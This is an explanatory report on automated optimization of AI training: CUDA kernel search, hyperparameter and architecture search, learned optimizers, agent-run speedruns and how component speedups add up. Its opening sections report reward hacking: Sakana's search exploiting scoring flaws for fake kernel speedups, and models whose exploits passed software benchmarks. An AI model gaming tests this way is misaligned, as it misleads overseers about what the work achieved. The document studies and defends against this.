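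### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA and then an evolutionary search to optimize it for speed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times, but also reported that some kernels were bogus. Outside users had looked at the code and found that the search had exploited flaws in the scoring.

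Sakana apologized and promised a revised paper, in a statement that the hardware site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results suggested the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

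In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. An improved version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 when the team excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Individual exploits had produced apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, on which its best kernels ran 2.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch on an H100. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, the calculation of weight changes that training requires. Each kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs, so the corrected system was still useful, though it fell far short of what Sakana had first announced.

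The stricter benchmark tests kernels with several input sizes and starting values, covers the backward pass, and measures time in more than one way. Lange and colleagues also timed finished kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their advantage, but one for a more complex network block kept its advantage.

Language models also checked kernels for errors before the kernels ran on a GPU. This raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. The checkers were right only 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the kind of error, so they can save computing time but cannot replace real tests.

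Other teams have tightened their evaluations too. *The FM Agent* (2025) cut the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of ten. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired KernelBench's flawed tasks and added more varied random inputs. It also made many tasks larger, because some had finished in microseconds and the time needed to start a kernel had obscured the differences between good and bad ones. The lab recommends the roofline bound as a check on cheating. A kernel that appears to finish the 4096×4096 multiplication in less than 0.14 ms on an H100 can't be doing all the work.

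### Leaving an optimizer unattended

These measures haven't ended the problem. The Stanford lab warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect, and it advises people to inspect any kernel with a very high score. The developer of a separate benchmark, described in Manifund's *KernelBench*, audits every result and has disqualified several impressive ones. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to screen the fastest kernels in Sakana's archive of about 30,000 for cheating before comparing its agents with them. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports the same problem outside GPU work, where 18% of recent models' attempts on a benchmark for speeding up ordinary software were exploits that passed the tests.

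More search makes this problem worse unless the tests improve. An agent that tries 300 kernels and keeps the fastest will tend to keep any fake it finds, because a fake can be faster than any genuine kernel. The highest scores therefore need the most scrutiny. One safeguard is to test the results on tasks the agent never sees during the search, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does for GPU kernels and other algorithms.

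How far a company can trust an unattended optimizer depends on what the optimizer may change. An autotuner can run overnight with little risk, but an agent that rewrites the whole kernel could introduce an error that appears only with unusual inputs, and a training run might go on for weeks before anyone noticed. METR points out that developers also check how a new kernel affects the whole model's performance and the stability of training. Those checks take much longer than timing a kernel. Gorantala and colleagues still have a programmer review the winning code before adding it to their library, and they describe automatically proving that the new code is equivalent to the old as an unsolved research problem.

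This is an obstacle for the strong version of the argument against the ban, though it may be temporary. Agents can already produce candidate kernels faster than people can check them, so better automatic checks would remove much of the remaining human work. An auditor who has to approve such an optimizer under Aguirre's rules would also need their own tests, because the search may have learned to inflate its scores on the developer's tests.

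## Automated search over hyperparameters and architectures

Testing a learning rate requires training a network, which takes far longer than the milliseconds a computer needs to time a kernel. There is usually no formula for the best value. The calculation that adjusts the weights doesn't extend easily to hyperparameters, which affect the final error through every step of the run. Some, such as the number of layers, can't change by a small amount. Developers therefore choose some settings, train, look at the result and try again. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) repeated one such search in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, for a program that finds the topics in Wikipedia articles. The program had only three settings to tune, but trying 288 combinations at five to ten hours each took 60 to 120 processor-days.

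### Bayesian optimization and Vizier

Bayesian optimization reduces the number of trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any untried settings it gives a predicted error, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is small near settings already tried and large far from them. The program then calculates the expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best error so far, counting a worse result as zero:

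EI = σ × (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), with γ = (best error − μ) / σ.

Here φ(γ) is the height of the standard bell curve at γ, and Φ(γ) is the area under the curve to the left of γ. Suppose the best error so far is 18%, and the program is considering three learning rates:

| Learning rate | μ (%) | σ | γ | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the best so far | 18.1 | 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.01 |
| Somewhat different | 17.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
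| Far from anything tried | 18.5 | 3.0 | −0.17 | 0.96 |

The program tries the last one, although its predicted error is the worst, because the large uncertainty leaves room for a big improvement. It then adds the result to the model and calculates again.

Snoek and colleagues used this method to tune nine settings of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The search reached an error of 14.98%, compared with 18% for a human expert, using a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the expert's. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, could not reproduce this result even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. Their own search reached 17.0%, so the true advantage over the expert may be closer to one percentage point than three.

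Google runs Bayesian optimization as an internal service called Vizier. The user lists the settings and their permitted ranges, Vizier suggests values, and the user's program returns a score. *Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the company's de facto tuning service. By 2024 it had tuned more than 70 million objectives at Google, according to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024), and Google also sells it to cloud customers. Automated tuning is routine at Google, but the number of uses doesn't measure how much any model improved.

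### Successive halving and Hyperband

Another way to save computation is to stop bad trials early. Successive halving starts many configurations, trains each for a short time, discards the worst and gives the rest more training. Despite the name, it often keeps a third instead of half. With 81 configurations and a full run of 81 passes through the data, it works like this:

| Round | Configurations | Passes per configuration | Total passes |
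|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 passes, the same as five full runs. Training all 81 configurations to the end would take 6,561. If the program resumes saved runs instead of restarting them, the search takes only 297.

It can discard configurations that improve slowly. A low learning rate can look bad after one pass and still give the best result after 81. Hyperband reduces this risk by also running more cautious versions of the search. One starts with 27 configurations trained for three passes each, another with nine for nine passes, and a third with six for 27 passes. The last trains five configurations in full. For a network that reads handwritten digits, starting with 27 configurations worked best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to know that beforehand.

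On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as the standard Bayesian methods. On photographs of house numbers, a Bayesian method that also stopped trials early did better than Hyperband, so combining Bayesian search with early stopping can help.

### Population-based training

Hyperband and ordinary Bayesian optimization look for fixed settings to use throughout a run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, changed the settings during training. Their method trains a population of networks simultaneously. In one version, each network in the bottom 20% periodically copies the weights and settings of a random network in the top 20%, then multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2. A network that copies a learning rate of 0.0004 continues with 0.00032 or 0.00048. The search takes about as long as a single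 run and produces a schedule of settings.

Population based training with 40 copies of a game-playing agent raised average performance on a set of three-dimensional games to 106% of the human level, compared with 93% for random search. The gain was much smaller for a translation model that people had already tuned heavily. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 22.30 to 22.65, and the method produced a learning-rate schedule that closely resembled the hand-made one. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) turned the method into a general service in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* and used it to train WaveNet, a speech generator.

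Populations of ten or fewer often gave poor results, and Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20. A developer who used this method for a frontier model would have to train 20 copies at once, each on a twentieth of the available chips.

### Neural architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, extended automatic search to the design of the network itself. A small network, the controller, describes a new network by specifying details such as the height, width and number of the filters in each layer, one at a time. The computer builds that network, trains it for 50 passes through the training data and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. Reinforcement learning then trains the controller, with this accuracy as the reward.

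The search on CIFAR-10 trained 12,800 networks, and its best design had an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which made the network five times as large and reduced the error to 3.65%. A smaller network designed by people reached 3.46%. The method did better on a small language benchmark, where it lowered the best perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 66.0 to 62.4.

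*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, reports that this work used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. It needed so much computation mainly because each network was trained from scratch only to measure its accuracy, and its weights were then thrown away. Pham, Guan and colleagues avoided this in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) with a method called ENAS, which treats every candidate as part of one large network and lets all the candidates share its weights.

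| Search | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs, 3–4 weeks | 400,000–540,000 | 3.65% |
| NASNet (2018) | 450 GPUs, 3–4 days | 32,400–43,200 | 2.65% |
| ENAS (2018) | 1 GPU, under 16 hours | Under 16 | 2.89% |

Much simpler methods later came close. Zoph and Le had reported that their controller beat random search. But in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar picked architectures at random, stopped the weak ones early, and got an error of 2.85%, slightly better than ENAS. A newer method, DARTS, still beat this random search. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from major conferences and found that none had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

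*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods on five sets of images with an even weaker baseline, the average of eight random architectures. The search did worse than this average in 13 of the 40 cases. On CIFAR-10, the best method gained 0.69 percentage points, while changes to the training procedure, such as longer training and altered copies of the images, made a difference of more than three. When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the space that DARTS searches, all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%.

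People had designed the search space so well that almost anything in it worked, much as Lisp had helped Lenat's AM. Much of the credit for the automatic searches therefore belongs to the people who decided what to search, which counts against the strong version of the argument.

### Transfer from small models to large ones

All these methods need many trials, but developers can typically train a frontier model only once at its largest scale, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes. So for large language models, they now tune small models and use the results to estimate the best settings for the large one.

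They can't simply copy the settings. In ordinary networks the best learning rate depends on the width, the number of units in a layer. With the update rule Adam, every weight changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. A unit adds up the contributions of all its inputs, and the changes tend to push in the same direction, so in a layer twice as wide the same learning rate changes the output about twice as much. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) corrects for this with a scheme called maximal update parametrization, or μP. In the hidden layers, it sets

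learning rate = base rate × (base width / width).

If a learning rate of 0.004 works best for a network 256 units wide, the hidden layers of a network 8,192 units wide get 0.000125, while the input layer keeps 0.004. The scheme also adjusts the output layer and the starting weights. The team tuned settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

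μP does not directly cover longer training, for which developers often use scaling laws. They train small models with many combinations of settings, find the best combination for each size, and fit a curve. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the best learning rate follows a power law in both the number of weights and the amount of data, while the best batch size depends mainly on the data. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) used models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights to predict settings for models of 4 and 10 billion.

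Such predictions become less certain the further they extend. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the training length (an exponent of 0.5), so a run four times as long needs half the rate. Earlier work had found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. For a run a hundred times as long, that range would mean dividing the rate by anything from about 4 to about 25.

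Developers' own formulas also disagree. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fitted its formulas on models of about 5 and 10 billion weights and got a learning rate about 60% higher than another developer's formula gave, after a rough correction for their different schedules. It also found that the fitted formula depended strongly on which data it used to measure the error.

### What tuning still yields

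Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple measured how much a more detailed search can speed up training. Developers usually tune one base value of each setting for the whole model. The team instead gave each of 13 types of component its own learning rate and other settings, and searched for good values on a model with 50 million weights. With the best shared values, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. The team then transferred the settings, without further tuning, to a model with about 1.3 billion weights and 400 to 600 times the training compute, where the speedup was about 1.3 times.

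A speedup of 1.3 means reaching the same error with 23% less computation, far more than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training. But the larger Apple run took only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D, and Grok 4's training took over two million times as much. The team reports that the gain shrinks slowly as models and data grow, but doesn't know whether the cause is imperfect transfer or a smaller benefit in large models. Frontier developers may have found some of these gains already.

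Older search methods worked poorly on this problem. Training breaks down if a learning rate is too high, and the highest workable rate can differ by a factor of a hundred or more between components. Random search tended to produce only failed runs or to miss the best region, and standard Bayesian optimization often failed because its model is built for smoother changes. The team succeeded with a random search that stayed near the best settings found so far.

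Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, also found that gains shrink as models grow. They compared AdamW, the usual update rule, with newer rules whose inventors had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. When they carefully tuned every rule, including AdamW, the best speedup was 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from comparing a well-tuned new rule with a poorly tuned old one.

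Transfer also reduces the computation needed for the search. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) covers further training of an existing model. Fitting the scaling laws on models with 100 million and 500 million weights took 92% less computation than running nine trials with the full 8-billion-weight model.

Transfer is less reliable for some newer designs and stages of training. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls reliable transfer for models with more than about 128 experts an open problem. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studied DPO, a method that further trains a finished model on pairs of better and worse answers. Of nine configurations, the same one was best for models with 0.6 billion and 1.7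 billion weights, but it was almost the worst at 4 billion. A developer who chose it from tests on the smaller models could do worse than by picking a configuration at random.

Rules based on the size of a training run would hardly affect this kind of search. One run of Apple's small model takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Even if a regulator counted every discarded trial, ten thousand runs would total about a two-thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP at which Aguirre would require registration.

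Tuning can only recover what a developer loses through poor settings. Once the settings are close to the best available, more search helps very little, and further gains have to come from changing the training method itself, for instance with a new update rule or different training code.

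## Learned optimizers and discovered training rules

Developers normally adjust a network's weights with update rules that people wrote. A training run applies its rule to every weight at every step, so a better rule could save computation throughout the run. Researchers have trained small networks to compute the updates and have run automatic searches for better formulas. More recently, they have also had language-model agents rewrite the whole training program.

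### From gradient descent to a learned rule

The simplest rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates the gradient, g, which measures how fast the error rises as that weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

new weight = weight − α × g,

where α is the learning rate. A weight with a large gradient moves a long way, and one with a small gradient hardly moves. Adam, a rule from 2014, evens out the steps by keeping two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Without some small corrections, the rule is

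new weight = weight − α × m / √v.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.001 and two weights have steady gradients of 100 and 0.01. At each step, gradient descent changes the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.00001, while Adam changes both by 0.001.

A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, U, that has its own parameters, θ:

new weight = weight − U(g, m, v, …; θ).

The inputs can also include the current loss or the fraction of the run completed. The same small network updates every weight, so it can train a model of any size.

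Researchers find θ by meta-training, which has two nested objectives. The inner objective is the usual one: U trains a network on some task and tries to lower its loss. The outer objective scores θ by how well that went:

L(θ) = average, over many tasks, of the loss after N steps of training with U.

Measuring L even once takes a lot of computation, because it means training networks from start to finish. The outer objective is also unstable, because each update affects all the later ones. A small disturbance that grew by 1% at every step would be over 400 million times as large after 2,000 steps, while one that shrank by 1% at every step would almost disappear. Calculating the effect of θ through the whole run therefore tends to give useless numbers. A common alternative is to add random noise to one copy of θ, subtract the same noise from another, train with both, and move θ towards the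 better copy. Averaging over many pairs smooths out the instability but requires even more training.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, meta-trained a learned optimizer on a far larger scale than anyone before them. A program generated the tasks by randomly combining network types, datasets, sizes and other details, and some tasks consisted of training other learned optimizers. In VeLO, a larger network processes each layer as a whole and generates a tiny network that updates the individual weights. Meta-training took about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPUs, roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put this at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. That would be around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the level at which Aguirre would require registration.

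The team tested VeLO, which needed no tuning, on 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one accelerator. VeLO beat 15 hand-designed rules on all of the tasks, although the team had tried 15 learning rates for each rule. It was more than four times as fast as tuned Adam on about half the tasks, and it beat a variant of Adam with 1,000 tuning trials per task on more than 85% of them.

VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those in its meta-training. On models with more than about 500 million weights, it fell behind tuned rules, and on a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable and lost to an untuned rule. Its advantage also faded as runs approached 200,000 steps. On a model of crystal properties, for example, it was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 or more its results got worse even in absolute terms. It also had trouble continuing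 a run past its planned end, which developers often need to do.

An independent test was less favorable still. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five ordinary rules at their default settings on four larger tasks. VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss, and it was not faster. It also needed some tuning, because the user has to enter the length of the run. On one task it reached the target training loss only when the team entered a run length of 75% of the time limit, and on another only when they entered the full limit. Rezk and colleagues think the original results looked better partly because most of the test tasks resembled those in VeLO's meta-training.

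### Cheaper successors

Moudgil and colleagues produced a more stable optimizer, Celo2, with only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on four tasks that involved classifying 8×8-pixel images. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate, as with Adam, so the network no longer has to learn how large its steps should be. It also uses a technique from Muon, a hand-designed rule from 2024 that treats the changes to a layer as a matrix and evens out their size in different directions.

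Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and beat both AdamW and VeLO there. On a model with 124 million weights, the better of two Celo2 versions practically tied with Muon, ending with a loss of 3.3559 to Muon's 3.3564.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for meta-training optimizers for long runs. Meta-training normally starts each run from random weights, so it spends much of its time on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. ELO often restarts from the point where an earlier run began to go wrong. It also trains the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon at first, then gradually phases this out. With less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, an ELO version of Celo2 beat Muon on models with 30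 million and 124 million weights, but Muon won at 1.3 billion.

These optimizers are now very cheap to produce, but a developer who already uses Muon has little reason to switch to them. The best learned optimizers get part of their performance from Muon.

### Searching for a formula

A search can look for a training rule written as a short program, which people can read and check, instead of training a network to act as the rule. *AutoML-Zero*, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, is an extreme example. Each candidate program began as three empty functions, for setting up a model, making predictions and learning from errors. An evolutionary search filled them with basic mathematical operations and tested the results on small tasks. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the standard way of training them, and later found refinements such as averaging the weights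 over time. People had invented all of this decades earlier or had found close equivalents.

In 2023 another Google team, led by Xiangning Chen, started a similar search from AdamW instead of an empty program. After the researchers had removed redundant lines from the winner, they had a rule called Lion. It combines the running average with the new gradient and uses only the sign of the result:

new weight = weight − α × sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g).

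Lion then updates its running average, m, and, like AdamW, shrinks the weights slightly. Every weight moves by the same amount. Lion stores only one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. The team reported that Lion cut the computation for pretraining some image models by up to a factor of five. On language models, it performed similarly to Adam or better.

Claims that newer training rules are faster need careful checking, since the speedups shrank when Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly. The fastest rules in their comparison, including Muon, all multiplied gradients by matrices, whereas Lion and Adam treat each weight separately. Wen and colleagues also found that comparing two rules partway through training can be misleading. A run usually improves quickly when its learning rate falls towards the end, so the rule that is behind at the halfway point may still finish ahead.

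Muon came from people competing to train a small model as fast as possible. Automatic searches have found useful rules, but in these comparisons none clearly beats the best human-designed rule on models with a billion weights.

### A rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent gets rewards instead of correct answers, so the training rule must also specify what the agent should learn from its experience. Human-designed rules usually have it predict future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in *Nature*, describes a method that learns what the agent should predict. A network takes an agent's past actions, predictions and rewards and produces targets for its future actions and predictions. Meta-training on a population of agents in many environments adjusts that network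 so that the agents earn more reward.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. According to a blog summary, *Paper Notes* (2026), it scored 13.86 on those games, better than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is relative to human players and averages the middle half of the results. The rule also worked on games outside its training set, such as NetHack. A second version, Disco103, learned from more varied environments and did better still. Some of the rule's predictions anticipated large rewards, or how random the agent's choices would soon be.

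Unlike Lion, Disco103 has no short formula. DeepMind released it as code together with its learned parameters (Berkowitz, 2025, *How DiscoRL Is Changing the Rules*). Disco103 is the strongest example here of an automatic search beating human-designed rules, and the search was narrow. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, but success in games is weak evidence that Disco103 would help with that.

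### Agents and the NanoGPT speedrun

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code, so researchers can give an agent one record and see how close it gets to the next.

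Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks this way and measured

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next human time).

If the old record was 10 minutes, the next was 8 and the agent reached 9.5, it recovered 25% of the improvement. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% on average. With pseudocode and written descriptions of the improvement, the best agent recovered 46%. When this agent built on its own earlier code instead of the human records, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

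Those were early-2025 models. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on a harder benchmark, recovering 9.3% of the progress humans had made in five months, with a fixed amount of computation (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). By April 2026, four of the speedrun's official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR (2026) called the agents' contributions relatively shallow, such as combining operations in one kernel and improving memory use in another.

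Agents then took the lead in a part of the competition that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The two agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, far more compute than the improvement saves on a model that trains in minutes. But if the gain carried over to the example run at Aguirre's cap, it would save 14 million chip-hours, a thousand times what the search used.

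### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a very simple system of this kind, autoresearch, in March 2026. It has three main files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may change. The third holds instructions that a person writes. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. In one early session that Garry's List describes, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, most of them to settings.

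Karpathy then ran it for about two days on nanochat, a project for training small language models that he had already tuned by hand. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. Combined, those changes also improved a 24-layer model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round cut it to 1.65 hours. For that round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun's code, and some of the gains came from new connections inside the network.

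This is good evidence that the changes were not specific to one model, a condition nanochat's rules also set for new records. But the models were tiny. Training the 24-layer version originally took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### From short runs to longer and larger ones

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a modified version of autoresearch. The agents had to use less of one resource, such as training time or data, while keeping the model's quality above a threshold. The best agent cut the time to reach that quality from 600 seconds to 210. A conventional hyperparameter search cut it only to 510, so the agents' changes to the code clearly helped. Some of these changes were substantial, such as reusing one block of the network at every layer, though this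 is already an active area of research. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also found that agents mostly combined and adapted known techniques.

The searches had trained each candidate for ten minutes. Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, alongside the original program. The table shows four of the six. The saving compares 30 minutes of training for each program with the time the original took to reach the same quality.

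| Goal of the search | Saving after 30 minutes | Ahead until | Bits per byte after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | 28.5% | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Less time | 34.5% | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Less data | 43.3% | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Less data | 34.4% | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Original program | – | – | 0.9295 |

The original program finished ahead of all six. The agents had chosen learning-rate schedules that suited short runs. In two of the programs, the learning rate reached its minimum within the first 30 minutes, so they could hardly improve after that. The savings at 30 minutes may also overstate the agents' improvement if the original program's learning rate was still high then, for the reason Wen and colleagues give.

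The ideas carried over better than the finished programs. Chen and colleagues collected the ideas and had an agent combine and adapt them in a new search with one-hour runs. The resulting model reached 0.9112 bits per byte, better than the original program's 0.9295 at the same size. This search could also tune everything for the longer run, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the earlier ideas.

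Some findings reverse when the model and task change. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first worked on an image classifier with 5.8 million weights and ten classes. Removing mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On a model with 22 million weights and 100 classes, restoring mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The number of classes and the size of the model may both have contributed. The agent had carried over its old settings and retested them only after a person told it to.

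None of these experiments came near the scale of a frontier model. METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems but still be unable to improve the highly optimized algorithms at leading companies.

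## How much component speedups accelerate AI development

AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for a Gemini kernel, which shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. A simple formula connects the two figures, and it can also be used to estimate roughly how much a faster component speeds up a whole training run, chip project or research program.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share f of it goes to a component that then becomes s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the component now takes f/s, so

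speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a component takes up a fraction f of development time and becomes s times faster, total development time falls by a fraction f × (1 − 1/s). Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. As s grows, the component's remaining time, f/s, shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

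Novikov and colleagues don't report the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but their results imply it. A speedup of s = 1.23 cuts the kernel's own running time by 18.7%. If that saving is 1% of all training time, then f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%.

| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Unlimited | 5.3% |

No improvement to this kernel could have shortened training by more than about 5.3%, the kernel's estimated share of training time. The 1% saving is rounded, and if the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between 2.7% and 8%.

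The law also applies to model development as a whole, because training is only part of it. If computing took half of the time between one model and the next, cutting computing time by 1% would shorten that gap by 0.5%, because the time spent collecting data, deciding what to try and checking the results would stay the same.

But the ceiling applies to speeding up one component at a time. If optimizers made every part of the job 1.23 times as fast, the whole job would be 1.23 times as fast. So the strong version of the argument against the ban depends on narrow optimizers covering nearly all of the work, because whatever they leave to people takes up a growing share of the time as the rest gets faster.

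### Effective compute

Gains in different parts of the process multiply when they all increase what a developer gets from a training run. Effective compute combines them:

effective compute = n × p × u × T × a.

As before, n is the number of chips, p their peak speed, u their utilization and T the running time, while a is the gain from better algorithms relative to a reference year. If chips become 10% faster, better kernels raise utilization by 10% and a new algorithm cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.3, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.3 ≈ 1.57.

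Anthropic calls such gains compute multipliers. Co-founder Tom Brown explained them to investors in the video for the company's November 2026 stock market launch, which Willison (2026) transcribed. In his hypothetical example, a multiplier of 4 means that a model that needed 100 units of compute needs only 25, or that the developer can use the 100 units for a model that would previously have needed 400. Brown said that multipliers stack and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself, but this was a sales pitch. Multipliers don't always stack fully, since two methods may remove the same waste.

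It helps to compare a multiplier with the rate at which developers are adding compute anyway. At about fivefold a year, a gain of m is worth log(m)/log(5) years of growth:

| Gain from automatic search | Multiplier | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | 1.007 | 1.6 days |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for the Gemini kernel | 1.01 | 2.3 days |
| Apple's per-component tuning, on a model with 1.3 billion weights | 1.3 | 60 days |
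| Karpathy's autoresearch, on a model of GPT-2's quality | 1.22 | 46 days |

The first two gains are at Google's scale. The last two come from small models, where improvements tend to be larger, and they probably overlap because autoresearch also does a lot of tuning.

All of these are one-off gains. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching a thousandfold increase in three years. A single multiplier of 1.3 would bring that date forward by about six weeks, and would do the same for a date ten years away. A new multiplier of 1.3 every year would raise the growth rate to thirteenfold a year and bring the three-year date forward by nearly four months. If the growth rate doubled in orders of magnitude, to a hundredfold a year, the developer would get there in 18 months. A narrow optimizer therefore matters much more if it keeps finding improvements than if it finds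 only one.

### When improvements feed on themselves

Whether improvements can keep coming depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth model most people use in this debate relates the efficiency of AI software, A, to the total research effort so far, I:

A = I^r.

Each doubling of total research effort produces r doublings of software efficiency. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who together work twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more effort than the last one. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.4 times as much effort, so the doubled workforce needs 19% more time than the last doubling took. If r is 2, it takes 1.4 times as much effort, and the doubled workforce needs 29% less time.

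| r | Effort compared with previous doubling | Months for first doubling | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12 | 14.3 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 | 8.5 | 3 |

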